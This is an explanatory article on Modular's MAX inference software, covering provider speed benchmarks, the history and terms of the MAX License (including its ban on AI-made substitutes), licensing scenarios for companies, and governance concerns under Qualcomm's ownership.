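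The order changes when the model reasons before it answers. In that mode, Artificial Analysis measured 488 tokens per second for SambaNova, 290.1 for Modular and 138.7 for FriendliAI. Modular delivered the first token of the answer slightly sooner than SambaNova, after 6.41 seconds compared with 6.82.

These results rank services, which differ in more than their software. Artificial Analysis labels Modular's endpoint NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Gemma's weights take up about a quarter as much memory in 4-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones, so a GPU has far less to read for each token. Providers that use more bits per number are at a disadvantage with any software. Hardware can matter even more. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* shows NVIDIA's GB300 rack system producing 3.6 times as many tokens per GPU as the B200, at the same speed per user, the same precision and with the same serving software,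 Dynamo SGLang. A provider could also increase each user's speed by putting fewer users on each GPU.

Rankings also change quickly. In May 2026, FriendliAI (2026) advertised first place for Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, at 71 tokens per second. It later reached almost twice that speed but ranked third. Modular's figure for Gemma without reasoning had fallen to 220 tokens per second on an Artificial Analysis page updated with data from late October. The drop could be due to heavier traffic, a change in the test or a change at Modular, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

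Modular does less well on GLM-5.3, a much larger model. Artificial Analysis calculates time per task from an endpoint's speed and the number of tokens that a typical benchmark task needs. In its *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, Modular's endpoint took 13.5 minutes, close to the middle of the 28 endpoints listed, and the fastest took 5.6 minutes. Modular's endpoint also failed on 7.3% of requests, but that figure includes rate limits and timeouts, so it may have more to do with capacity than with MAX. Modular's DeepSeek and Qwen endpoints had no failures.

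Modular has cited a second outside source, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers. In August 2026, Modular disclosed that it had served OpenRouter's customers for several months under the name ModelRun, and said its endpoints had "consistently ranked at or near the top" for latency and throughput. Modular gave no figures, so this adds little to the results from Artificial Analysis.

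### MiniMax's production traffic

The best evidence that MAX works at scale is its use by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. MiniMax runs its M3 model on a dedicated Modular deployment, which according to Modular handles "billions of tokens per minute" of production traffic. Modular implemented M3 natively in MAX, wrote special kernels for the model's sparse attention, and tuned the deployment to MiniMax's traffic.

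One billion tokens per minute is about 17 million per second. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for M3 with vLLM on a B300, this would take roughly 1,500 GPUs. It could take far fewer if Modular's count includes cached prompt tokens, which take very little computation to process. Either way, the deployment is large, and a company would be unlikely to run it on software that crashed often or wasted much of its hardware.

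The MiniMax deployment doesn't show that MAX is faster than the alternatives. MiniMax's co-founder praised its "SOTA performance and cost per token" in a statement that Modular published, but the statement contains no measurements. Outsiders can't send test requests to a dedicated deployment, and Modular isn't among the nine providers in Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The result also depended on Modular's engineers tuning MAX for one customer, so a team that runs MAX with default settings may have an experience closer to the forum user's.

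### What outsiders can check now

As of early December 2026, there was no sign of an independent speed test of the code Modular published on October 22. The late October figures from Artificial Analysis are independent, but they are for Modular's hosted service, which may run a different version with different settings.

With the source, people can investigate why MAX was faster or slower than another system in a test. They could already install MAX and compare it with vLLM, as the forum user did. If MAX is faster, they could now turn off one fusion rule in the graph compiler, rebuild it and measure how much of the lead disappears. They could also look into a slower result by checking whether the runtime was replaying a device graph or launching every kernel separately. Publishing the exact version and changes they used would let others repeat the test.

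The source code is less helpful for checking the endpoint rankings, because it doesn't show which chips Modular Cloud uses or how many users share each chip.

A convincing test would run MAX and its rivals on the same chip, with the same model and number format, at loads from one request to a hundred or more. Since release 26.3, MAX's benchmarking command has been able to run a range of loads, clear the prefix cache between runs and save the results. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open benchmark, would be an obvious place for such a test. Its agent test compares complete systems, including the chip, inference engine, precision and scheduler, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. MAX was missing from the rankings for MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, which included only versions of vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang. An entry for MAX on the B200 and the MI355X would test Modular's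 portability claim more directly than anything published so far.

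## What the MAX License allows and forbids

A researcher who changes MAX to explain a benchmark result and wants to publish the changed version has to check two licences. Apache 2.0 covers the kernels and clearly allows both changing and publishing them. The MAX License covers the graph compiler, the runtime and the backends. It allows the researcher to change them, but it is less clear about publishing the changed copy.

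### The permissions and the known ban

Modular lets anyone build and distribute commercial products with MAX free of charge, and now also lets them modify and extend it. The permission to modify is the biggest change, because Modular's earlier terms banned even attempts to work out the source code.

Distributing a product built with MAX may differ from distributing MAX itself. A photo editor that uses MAX to run its models is clearly a product built with MAX, but a copy of MAX with one altered fusion rule might not be. The researcher could reduce the problem by publishing only a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, for readers to apply to their own copies. A patch usually still contains a few lines of the original code, so this wouldn't fully solve the problem.

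The licence bans feeding MAX to an AI system to produce a substitute, so whether the ban applies depends on the purpose. A developer who asks a coding assistant why two operations failed to fuse gives the assistant part of MAX, but isn't trying to replace MAX. A competitor that has a model translate the graph compiler into another language, and then sells the result, is doing what the ban describes. Harder cases fall in between, such as using an assistant to write a small compiler for one kind of model with MAX's source as a reference.

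Modular probably wanted this ban because copyright alone might not stop such a rewrite. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the ideas behind it. Companies have long relied on this distinction to make compatible products, typically by having one team describe what a program does and another write new code from the description. That used to be slow and expensive for something as large as a compiler, but AI has made it much cheaper.

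The exact October wording remains unconfirmed on patents, attribution, termination, later changes to the terms, hosted services, and the distribution of MAX on its own. Modular's older licences had rules on most of these points, but they are a poor guide to a licence that Modular calls "radically simplified". Anyone whose plans depend on one of these points should read the current text or ask Modular.

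### The parts that stay under Apache 2.0

Modular's October announcement lists the Mojo kernel library and Mojo programming interfaces among the parts of MAX that were already under Apache 2.0. Modular also uses Apache 2.0 for the Mojo language and calls the license "the gold standard for programming languages and compilers" because it suits so many kinds of application.

The models, the serving library and the Python interface are very likely also under Apache 2.0 with LLVM's exceptions. An older description of Modular's public repository applied that licence to its code and all contributions, and a developer was still quoting the description in May 2026, when all three parts were already public. Developers can confirm this by checking the licence file or header.

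According to the same description, the "usage and distribution" of MAX and Mojo fell under Modular's own Community License. This confused people, but the Community License applied because the package they installed contained the closed compiler and runtime as well as the repository's open-source files. Someone could copy a kernel from the repository into another project under Apache 2.0, but running the same kernel through MAX meant accepting Modular's terms as well.

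The labels on Modular's packages don't yet reflect the new licences. In late November 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an automatic index of software projects, listed four Modular packages on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. All four had the label "LicenseRef-MAX-Platform-Software-License", including Mojo 1.2.0 and its separately packaged compiler, although Modular had open-sourced both in August. The label doesn't override the licence, but many companies scan these labels automatically, and a scanner could reject Mojo as proprietary software.

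Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for anyone who follows its conditions. Modular could publish next year's kernels under different terms, but it couldn't withdraw the Apache license from kernels it has already released.

### From a ban on competitors to a limit of eight chips

Modular's terms dated August 28, 2024 let people use MAX in their applications for free, but companies needed Modular's explicit permission to use it for "Competitive Activity". This meant offering a commercial, publicly available service whose primary purpose was to provide AI infrastructure to others, such as training, inference or hosting for either.

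The ban didn't apply to internal or personal software, and it didn't apply retroactively, so a developer whose product was allowed at first would not break the terms if Modular later entered the same market. In March 2025, rubn asked in *Is model building under the community license?* about AI agents that other companies might host and offer as part of an inference service. Modular replied that building and releasing them was "totally fine". The question was about publishing agents, not selling infrastructure, but a hosting company whose main business was running them on MAX would still have come under the written definition.

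The licence also barred users from modifying MAX and let them redistribute parts of it only inside an application that had substantial functions of its own. Applications could run only on supported hardware, and Modular had sole discretion to refuse requests to use custom chips. Modular could end the licence if a user took part in any legal proceeding against it, apparently even one unrelated to MAX. It could also discontinue the terms if it decided that continuing them was no longer commercially viable.

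In April 2025, Modular replaced these terms after users complained that they were restrictive and confusing. Modular's *A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo* (2025) set out three levels:

- Research, hobby and other non-commercial work was free on any device.
- Commercial production was free on x86 and ARM CPUs and on NVIDIA GPUs.
- Commercial production on other accelerators was free for up to eight devices.

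The limit of eight hardly mattered at first, because MAX didn't yet support any other accelerators. It began to matter when Modular added support for AMD's data-centre GPUs that June. A typical AMD server holds eight GPUs, so a start-up reached the limit with its first server and needed a separate agreement for its second. With NVIDIA servers, it could add as many as it liked. The licence therefore gave MAX's users a reason to stay with NVIDIA, even though MAX was meant to make switching easy.

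A user named qdaicho made a similar complaint on Modular's forum, in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*. The user asked whether there was a technical reason for treating NVIDIA differently, and whether MAX would stop working on a ninth device or the limit was only a matter of compliance. Modular promised to "have more to say soon", but didn't answer either question there.

The limit seems to have relied mainly on users' compliance, since the licence text of March 20, 2026 made them responsible for monitoring it themselves (Modular, 2026). This version dropped the ban on Competitive Activity but added duties for companies that used MAX in commercial production. They had to notify Modular within 30 days, let it use their names and logos in its marketing, and display "Powered by Modular" conspicuously on each product. In 2025, Modular had said that it asked successful users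 to share a logo and a short story.

The March text also kept the old rule about supported hardware. A chipmaker with five prototype accelerators was below the limit of eight but still needed Modular's permission to run an application on them.

The March 2026 terms gave users some protection if Modular discontinued MAX. They could keep using it permanently, but not redistribute it, if the reasons for discontinuing it were unrelated to their own conduct. Under the 2024 terms, they had to stop using MAX when the licence ended. However, Modular now described the answers on its pricing page only as guidance, whereas in 2024 it had called them "binding".

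Modular dropped the device restrictions in August 2026 and promised to make the source available. The table compares the two older license texts with what is clear about the current one.

| Question | August 2024 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company use MAX in a commercial product? | Yes, except for competing AI infrastructure | Yes, within the device limit | Yes, without fees or royalties |
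| On which chips? | Supported hardware only | Any number of x86, ARM and NVIDIA devices, and eight others | Modular dropped the device limits in August |
| May users modify MAX? | No | No, apart from the open-source parts | Yes |
| May they sell AI infrastructure that runs on MAX? | Only with permission | No specific ban | Unconfirmed |
| Must they advertise their use of MAX? | No | Yes, in commercial production | Unconfirmed |
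| Does suing Modular put the licence at risk? | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |

### How the licence compares with the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition. A licence has to meet all ten of its criteria, five of which matter most for MAX.

| Criterion | Requirement | August 2024 terms | MAX License |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free redistribution | Anyone may sell the software or give it away in a collection of programs, without royalties | Fail | No royalties, but distributing MAX on its own is unconfirmed |
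| 2. Source code | The program includes source code | Fail | Meets it for the published parts |
| 3. Derived works | Anyone may modify the software and distribute the result under the same terms | Fail | Allows modification, but distributing a modified MAX is unconfirmed |
| 6. Fields of endeavour | No limits on what people use the program for | Fail, because of Competitive Activity | Fail, because of the ban on AI-made substitutes |
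| 10. Technology neutrality | No term depends on a particular technology | Fail, because of the hardware rule | Probably fail |

The MAX License fails the sixth criterion, which is enough to show that it isn't open source. Making a substitute is a use of the source code, and an open-source licence has to allow it, though Modular might argue that its ban concerns how somebody makes a competing program and not the field in which anyone uses MAX. People have used LLVM's source to build compilers that compete with other LLVM-based compilers, without needing permission.

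A ban that applies to AI systems but not to human programmers seems to conflict with the wording of the tenth criterion, though not with its original purpose. The Open Source Initiative added the criterion mainly because some licences required users to click a button, which isn't possible with every way of distributing software.

The licence doesn't meet the definition, but for many users that will never matter. A company that only runs models and occasionally fixes a bug needs the source and permission to change it, and now has both. It matters more to people who want to build a rival, or who need to be sure they could continue MAX without Modular. It also matters to Linux distributions such as Debian, which accept software into their main collections only under licences that meet very similar criteria.

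The definition covers only the licence and doesn't require a project to accept contributions or publish its plans. Modular made the same distinction when it opened Mojo's standard library in 2024, writing that doing things right meant more than "making source code available". So it also published the library's revision history and accepted changes from outsiders.

### Apache 2.0 and the Business Source License

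The Business Source License is probably the best-known source-available licence. The database company MariaDB developed it, and HashiCorp adopted it in 2023 for Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers. The licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code, but allows production use only as far as the owner specifically grants it. HashiCorp grants production use except in products that compete with its own. After at most four years, each version automatically moves to an open-source licence.

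| | Apache 2.0 | Business Source License | MAX License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial production | Allowed | Depends on the owner's grant | Allowed |
| Distributing a modified version | Allowed | Allowed, under the same licence | Unconfirmed for MAX on its own |
| Building a competitor | Allowed | Usually forbidden | Forbidden if made by feeding MAX to an AI system |
| Patents | Express grant | No express grant | Unconfirmed |
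| Becomes open source | Already is | Within four years | Unconfirmed |

The MAX License is simpler than the Business Source License for a company that wants to run MAX in production, because its general permission already covers commercial products. With the Business Source License, the company has to read a different grant for each program. But the Business Source License has the advantage of an automatic move to open source, so users know the latest date on which the restrictions will end. Modular has written that it expects its approach "to continue evolving", and it gave Mojo, which did become open source, as a precedent. That is encouraging, but users can't plan around it as they could around a date.

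Apache 2.0 offers its clearest protection on patents. Permission to copy a program doesn't always include permission to use a patented method inside it. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code also licenses any of their patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. Users who file a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes their own patent lose this patent licence but keep the right to copy the code. By contrast, Modular's 2024 and March 2026 terms let the company end the whole licence over any kind of lawsuit.

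The Apache License's patent grant covers the kernels but not the graph compiler. If Modular or its owner has patented a method of fusing operations, for example, a company that uses the method in MAX relies on the MAX License for permission. A company with a lot at stake should have a lawyer read the patent terms before it builds on the compiler.

Apache 2.0 requires little attribution. A company that distributes the code must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it has changed. It doesn't have to put a badge on its product or tell the owner that it uses the code.

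### Selling an app or an inference service

Suppose a start-up sells an app that transcribes doctors' notes, and runs the speech model with MAX on three servers with eight AMD GPUs each. In March 2026 it would have needed a separate agreement, because its 24 GPUs exceeded the limit of eight, and it would have had to display "Powered by Modular" in the app. Now it can charge for the app without paying Modular, however many GPUs it uses. Before launch, it should still check whether the October text requires a badge or notice.

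The start-up could also change the runtime to suit its model. If the model ran on the start-up's own servers, customers would receive only text, so the start-up would have no reason to distribute MAX. If it later sold a version that hospitals could install themselves, each copy would contain MAX. Modular's announcement allows this too, because the version would still be a commercial product built with MAX.

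A cloud company that sells inference is in a less certain position. It might rent out GPUs and charge customers per token for running open models on MAX, as Modular Cloud does. In 2024 this was the clearest example of a Competitive Activity. The March 2026 terms did not specifically ban it, so the company could have offered the service on any number of NVIDIA GPUs.

The October permission for commercial products would ordinarily include a hosted service, and Modular's summary of it doesn't exclude competitors. But the licence's actual terms could be narrower than the summary, and this company would be competing directly with Modular. It would be sensible to get written confirmation before buying hardware, especially since switching to another server such as vLLM would be expensive once customers depended on the service. The Apache-licensed kernels don't carry this risk. The company could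 use them in its own inference service, without the MAX compiler or runtime, though it would have to replace what those parts do.

### Shipping MAX with a new chip

A chipmaker that shipped its own version of MAX would distribute far more of Modular's code than the other companies would. Chipmakers can now write and test a backend without asking permission, and Modular names hardware vendors among the groups that should have "the freedom to innovate on top of the entire stack".

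It is unclear whether the chipmaker may give the result to its customers. The chipmaker could argue that the chip and its software together form a commercial product built with MAX. Modular could reply that the software is a modified MAX under another company's name. This matters because Modular designed the licence partly to prevent incompatible versions of MAX. A chipmaker should settle the question with Modular before promising the software to anyone.

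The chipmaker can depend less on the answer by keeping its work separate. Apache 2.0 allows it to ship new kernels and a modified Mojo compiler that generates code for its chip. If the rest of its backend can be a plugin, customers could install the standard version of MAX from Modular and add the plugin. The chipmaker would then distribute its own code and Apache-licensed code, but no modified copy of the graph compiler or runtime. This wouldn't work if the chip needed changes deep inside the graph compiler.

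The ban on AI-made substitutes could apply to a chipmaker that tries to avoid the licence. Its engineers are not allowed to give an AI assistant MAX's source and ask for an equivalent compiler to ship under the company's own terms. They can still use an assistant to help write a MAX backend, because a backend extends MAX and doesn't replace it.

### Publishing a Python package that needs MAX

A thread on Modular's forum titled *License compliance for a Python wheel that uses MAX* was active on October 23, 2026, the day after the release. A wheel is a ready-built package that Python users can install with one command. How the license applies to a wheel depends mainly on whether the wheel contains MAX or only lists it as a dependency.

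If the developer lists MAX as a dependency, the wheel contains only the developer's own code. When someone installs it, Python's installer downloads MAX separately, from Modular's page on PyPI. The developer hasn't distributed any part of MAX, and each user receives it from Modular under Modular's terms. If the developer instead copies MAX's files into the wheel, every download distributes those files, and the developer has to follow the licence's rules for distribution.

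Modular explained this distinction in May 2026, under the earlier licence. In *General Licensing Question*, Synaptic724, who planned to publish a package written in Python and Mojo, asked what its users would have to do. Modular's staff answered that a developer who only listed Mojo as a dependency should mention the dependency and the Community License in the package's licence file or README. A developer who bundled parts of Modular's software had to include the required notices, add substantial functions and use consistent terms. People who only installed or tested the package didn't have to display "Powered by Modular", but a business that used it in a commercial product did.

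The details of that answer are out of date, particularly for Mojo, which is now under Apache 2.0. But the distinction between depending on software and distributing it applies to almost any licence whose conditions concern copying, not just Modular's old terms, so listing MAX as a dependency is still the safer choice.

Listing MAX as a dependency is also less work than bundling it. According to PyPI's *MAX*, release 26.7 has 15 wheels, one for each combination of five Python versions and three types of machine, totaling 192.9 MB. A developer who bundled MAX would have to build matching versions of the package and replace them whenever Modular fixed a bug. With a dependency, the installer picks the right wheel automatically.

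Synaptic724 wanted to offer the package under the AGPL, an open-source licence, and also sell a proprietary licence. The AGPL requires anyone who distributes a combined program to offer all of it under the AGPL, without extra restrictions. Modular's staff pointed out that a developer can't put Modular's code under the AGPL. Bundling that code with the package could therefore leave others unable to redistribute the package legally. A developer who owns all of the package's own code can add an exception that expressly allows combining it with MAX. Anyone else who has contributed code under the AGPL would also have to agree to the exception.

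The developer of an ordinary package today should list MAX as a dependency, release the package's own code under any licence they choose, and mention in the README that MAX comes under separate terms. The README should link to the current MAX License rather than copy an old version. The 2024 text is still easy to find, and ScanCode LicenseDB (2024), a catalogue that helps software recognise licences, has an entry for it. A user who read that version could wrongly conclude that MAX still bans changes and custom chips.

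## Who controls MAX under Qualcomm

Qualcomm, which sells AI chips, has owned Modular since July 29, 2026. Modular writes the MAX License and decides which changes go into MAX, so any other chipmaker that relies on MAX is relying on a competitor's software.

### The purchase and Qualcomm's reasons

Qualcomm announced its deal to buy Modular on June 24, 2026, without giving a price. It expected to issue up to 19.2 million shares, worth just under $4 billion at the time, according to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. That included $300 million for Modular's employees. *Qualcomm Acquires AI Startup Modular To Challenge NVIDIA's Dominance* (Sweezy, 2026) puts the all-stock deal at $3.9 billion, while Peddie gives a range starting at $3.1 billion. Investors had valued Modular at $1.6 billion nine months earlier.

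Modular's founders and about 150 employees were due to join Qualcomm, and Modular was to remain a separate entity "for the foreseeable future". Lattner became Qualcomm's executive vice president for advanced AI software and platforms. Davis runs Modular as general manager, according to a forum post about the completed sale.

When Qualcomm announced its purchase of Modular, it argued that the cost of inference depends on how much work a chip does per watt, and that developers need good software to get that performance. Most of Qualcomm's revenue comes from mobile chips, and it wanted a software foundation for its move into data centres. It also expected the deal to allow "optimal day-zero performance" on its new AI hardware.

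Peddie suggests a simpler motive. A developer who can't leave CUDA can't choose Qualcomm's chips, so Qualcomm has more to gain from free, portable software than from selling compiler licences.

These reasons can conflict. MAX has to run well on NVIDIA's chips to loosen CUDA's hold, because many developers already have them. But it will run well on a new Qualcomm chip from its first day only if engineers work on that chip before its release. If Modular doesn't have enough engineers to do both, somebody at Qualcomm or Modular has to choose.

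Modular promised in August to continue "supporting and optimizing for" a broad range of hardware, including chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's. Qualcomm had committed more generally to an open ecosystem when it completed the purchase, and said that Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud would continue as products and brands. Other chipmakers could not enforce either statement. Under the MAX License, Modular has no obligation to provide support, fixes or updates to anyone.

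### Who decides what goes into the code

Outsiders usually propose a change to a public project through a pull request, which somebody with merge rights has to accept. Under Modular's guide for kernel contributors, someone who wants to make a larger change to the kernel library writes a proposal. Others can show support with a thumbs-up, but a lead for MAX's kernels, presumably a Modular employee, decides and has to explain any rejection. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a similar public rule for the graph compiler, the runtime or the backends.

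The work of reviewing contributions is probably a big reason Modular decided to begin with bug fixes in MAX. When it explained in August why it wasn't yet accepting changes to the Mojo compiler, Modular said it had learned that it needed to be "deliberate" about contributions, "particularly in today's era of AI coding" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Mojo 1.0*).

Other projects have reached the same conclusion. *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (Godot Foundation, 2026) explains that the Godot game engine has few qualified reviewers, and that AI has made pull requests easier to write but no easier to review. The web browser Ladybird went further and stopped accepting public pull requests. Kling (2026) argues in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a large patch is no longer a sign of effort and good faith. Neither project has a chip business to protect, so Modular's caution isn't good evidence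 that Qualcomm wants to keep outsiders away.

A bug fix is relatively easy to judge because the contributor can show a case that fails without the change and works with it. A new fusion rule or a change to the backend interface takes much longer to assess, and Modular's engineers may have to maintain it for years after accepting it.

Modular has been more open with Mojo. It has accepted contributions to the standard library since 2024, and Singh, writing for *Open Source For You*, reports more than 1,100 community pull requests. When Modular published the Mojo compiler in August, it aimed to accept outside changes by the end of the year. It began accepting them in September and moved its internal list of compiler issues to GitHub, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026). If MAX follows the same pattern, Modular might accept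 more than bug fixes within months.

Modular's decisions about what to merge matter more for MAX than for Mojo, because MAX's licence gives contributors fewer options if Modular rejects their changes. Modular's October announcement didn't say clearly whether people could distribute a modified MAX, but the licence allows it in object code, the compiled form that machines can run but people can't easily read. People may publish modified source only in a fork (a copy of Modular's official repository), and only to contribute to a Modular project.

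| | Mojo compiler | Kernel library | Graph compiler, runtime and backends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | MAX License |
| Outside contributions | Since September 2026 | Accepted | Bug fixes at first |
| What a contributor can do if Modular rejects a change | Publish a separate version with its source | Publish a separate version with its source | Distribute a modified version as object code |

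If Modular rejects a chipmaker's change to the graph compiler, the chipmaker can still ship its modified version to customers in compiled form, but it can't start an independent public project and invite other companies to help maintain the source.

### What the alliance would let chipmakers decide

Modular's planned alliance programme would include hardware makers, model developers, cloud companies and data-centre operators. In August, Modular said partners would have "a direct role" in integrating MAX, optimising it for their platforms and helping to shape its direction. Only the last of these concerns decisions about MAX, and Modular hasn't published any rules for how partners would take part in them.

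A chipmaker would want to know whether partners vote and whether Qualcomm could overrule them. It would also want to know who approves changes to the backend interface and how much notice partners get, since a change could break its backend shortly before a product launch. Modular's website menu describes the programme as "LLVM, but for AI", which doesn't answer these questions.

The alliance doesn't appear to have started. On October 22, Modular expected to launch it "in the next few months". An index of Modular's blog posts up to November 4 lists no launch, and there was no sign of one by early December.

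At least one other chipmaker, the AI start-up d-Matrix, is interested. Its founder, Sid Sheth, called the company's partnership with Modular "such a natural fit" in the August announcement. Modular also presented HTEC's TPU port as an example of what the alliance could do. But HTEC is an engineering firm, so its work doesn't show that a large competitor of Qualcomm would accept the arrangement.

### Modular's argument about fragmentation

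Modular designed the MAX License partly to keep MAX from splitting into incompatible versions. Its argument has three premises:

1. Shared infrastructure tends to split, because each chipmaker keeps its own version.
2. Incompatible versions defeat the purpose of MAX, which is portability.
3. Licence terms can prevent such a split.

MAX could split into incompatible versions. Suppose a chipmaker adds an operation to the graph compiler for an unreleased chip and keeps the change private. Modular then rewrites the same part of the compiler in its next release. The chipmaker has to redo its change or stay on the old version. If it stays, new models may run only on Modular's version, and models that use the chipmaker's operation will run only on the chipmaker's. If five chipmakers did this, a developer who wanted to support everyone would have to test six versions.

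That would be close to the situation Modular set out to end. Lattner (2025) wrote in *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?* that the company's aims included uniting hardware makers and "an industry of competing interests". In September 2026, he told Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit that each hardware team had had to build its own software from scratch, according to 안 (2026), in *[스냅드래곤 서밋 2026] 퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대*.

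The second premise is hard to dispute, but it applies only to differences that could stop someone's model from running, such as a change to the operations that the compiler accepts. A private change that makes a kernel faster doesn't have that effect.

### What happened with OpenCL, MLIR and LLVM

OpenCL is a standard for programming GPUs and other processors from different makers. Lattner was one of the lead engineers who implemented it at Apple in 2008. Apple then contributed it to the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, so that other companies would adopt it.

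In Modular's *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?* (2025), Lattner says OpenCL suffered because the chipmakers on its committee wanted a common standard but were also competitors. Describing a planned feature to the committee would have given rivals a head start, so companies kept new features secret until their chips had shipped, and offered them through extensions for their own hardware. Apple found the committee far too slow and created its own system, Metal. It never brought OpenCL to iOS and later deprecated it on macOS. OpenCL is still widely used on Android and in specialised chips, but it never became the main platform for AI.

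Lattner's account supports the premise that shared infrastructure tends to split, although he was a participant and his company sells an alternative. It offers little evidence about licences, because the problems he describes came from secrecy and slow decisions. A licence can't make a chipmaker reveal its next product, and it couldn't have kept Apple from leaving.

Modular makes the decisions itself, which avoids the delays of a committee but not the secrecy problem. That problem may get worse, because a chipmaker that needs MAX's interface changed before a launch may have to explain why to a company that Qualcomm owns.

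MLIR is a less clear example. In October, Modular linked its remark about the challenges of major open-source projects to an article about MLIR from the same series. The toolkit is still shared, but the compilers built with it aren't interchangeable. MAX has its own dialects, such as MO and MOGG, while OpenAI's kernel language Triton uses others. This resembles the split Modular warns about, and Modular added to it by keeping the graph compiler closed until October. But MLIR's designers intended some of this variety, since the toolkit exists to let people define dialects for their own problems.

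LLVM is the strongest evidence against the third premise, or at least against the need for special terms. Its licence allows anyone to fork the code and keep the result closed. Apple and AMD, among others, ship their own versions, but the public version still supports processors from many companies, including Qualcomm. Companies have a good reason to contribute their changes to the public version, because otherwise they have to reapply them to every release. Modular also chose LLVM's licence for Mojo, even though incompatible versions of Mojo could make MAX's kernels less portable too.

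Modular could reply that MAX is more vulnerable than LLVM. Most programmers use LLVM through languages such as C++, which have their own standards, so a C++ program usually doesn't depend on one company's version of LLVM. A MAX model, however, depends directly on MAX's operations. The distinction is reasonable, but it mainly supports protecting those operations, and the MAX License restricts much more.

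NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) compares Modular, which has a single owner, with the UXL Foundation, a consortium behind a similar effort called oneAPI. According to NAND Research, Modular can move faster but depends on Qualcomm's continued investment and neutrality. The speed advantage supports having one organisation in charge of MAX, but it doesn't show that outsiders should be unable to maintain a public version of the source.

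The MAX License also doesn't fit the stated goal very well. OpenNET's *Релиз языка программирования Mojo 1.2 и публикация кода движка MAX Framework* (2026) reports that the licence forbids incompatible versions for particular hardware, but the licence has no explicit clause to that effect and no compatibility test. It lets a chipmaker ship an incompatible MAX as object code, which is roughly what Modular says it wants to avoid. It also bars outside developers from publishing even a fully compatible version as an independent source project, which would do much less harm to portability.

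A more direct solution would be to let anyone publish modified source but reserve the name "MAX" for versions that pass a public set of tests. Khronos uses such tests for OpenCL. Those tests give developers a common core to rely on, but they didn't stop companies from adding extensions, so similar tests for MAX wouldn't solve the whole problem.

### The dispute over neutrality

Analysts raised the question of neutrality on the day of the announcement. In Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), Holger Mueller said it would be "key" for Modular to keep working across platforms under an owner with its own inference products. NAND Research sees Modular's dependence on one parent as its weakest point, because other chipmakers haven't had time to test Qualcomm's neutrality.

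Qualcomm could gain an advantage without removing a competitor's backend, by assigning more of Modular's engineers to its own chips or letting support for a competitor's new chip arrive six months late. Outsiders would have trouble telling this from ordinary priorities. 안 reports that Qualcomm has already begun extending Modular's software from its data-centre chips to Snapdragon, its chips for PCs and other devices. That is a sensible use of the purchase, but the work competes for the same engineers' time.

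Competitors may also worry about sharing information with Qualcomm. MAX may collect usage data, and the licence allows Modular and its affiliates, which include Qualcomm, to use that data for any purpose. It also lets them use any suggestions they receive. A company testing an unreleased accelerator would be wise to find out what MAX collects and to ask for a separate agreement before discussing its plans.

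The patent licence comes from Modular and covers MAX "as delivered". Qualcomm Incorporated, the parent company, holds the vast majority of the group's patents and licenses them itself, so a chipmaker that modifies MAX may not have a licence to Qualcomm's own patents.

Modular's conduct since the purchase has been fairly reassuring. Release 26.7 came out nearly three months after the deal closed, and according to OpenNET it made models run considerably faster on NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI355. Modular has also published its backends for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips, so Qualcomm's competitors can at least check whether the code for their own chips gets worse. The plugin for Qualcomm's Dragonfly is still closed.

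AMD's appearance at Modular's August conference is another good sign. ServeTheHome calls it "a big step" for a company that could have treated Qualcomm as a competitor. But appearing on stage requires very little of AMD. It would be a much stronger sign if AMD's engineers started maintaining the AMD backend in Modular's repository.

Qualcomm also has a commercial reason to be neutral for now, because few developers would adopt MAX if it ran badly on the NVIDIA and AMD chips they already use. This reason could weaken if Qualcomm's own data-centre chips become popular, so neutral behaviour in 2026 is only limited evidence that Qualcomm will still be neutral in 2030.

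Modular has changed MAX's terms at least three times since April 2025. Most of the changes loosened them, but the old limit of eight accelerators from makers other than NVIDIA shows how a licence can favour one chipmaker. Modular set that limit as an independent company, so this risk predates Qualcomm's ownership.

Under the current licence, new terms apply only to later releases. Anyone who has already downloaded a version can keep using it under its original terms, unless they commit a material breach. This would help a company that runs one stable model for years. It would help a chipmaker less, because an old version of MAX wouldn't support the new models and chips that keep appearing.

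If Qualcomm closed MAX again, the companies that depended on it could keep developing the kernels, the Mojo compiler and the other Apache-licensed parts together in public. But they would have to maintain private copies of the graph compiler and runtime, or write replacements without feeding the old source to an AI system. The private copies would soon diverge. Closing MAX to gain more control could therefore cause the fragmentation that Modular warns about, which is a reason for Qualcomm not to do it.

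A chipmaker could avoid much of this risk by supporting PyTorch or vLLM instead. Both belong to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, so no single chipmaker owns them. IBM has shown that this is practical by extending PyTorch's compiler to support its Spyre accelerator. NAND Research notes that PyTorch's compiler and Triton have a larger developer base than Modular and are more deeply integrated with existing frameworks.

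Peddie asks why Qualcomm didn't hand Modular's software to Khronos. Lattner's experience with OpenCL is probably a large part of the reason, along with Modular's preference for small design teams over committees.

But a foundation doesn't have to design software by committee. The PyTorch Foundation leaves technical decisions to the project's maintainers, and Meta, which created PyTorch, has long employed many of them. Modular could similarly give MAX to a foundation while its own engineers kept leading the work. Qualcomm would lose the power to change the licence on its own, which is the power its competitors have most reason to worry about.

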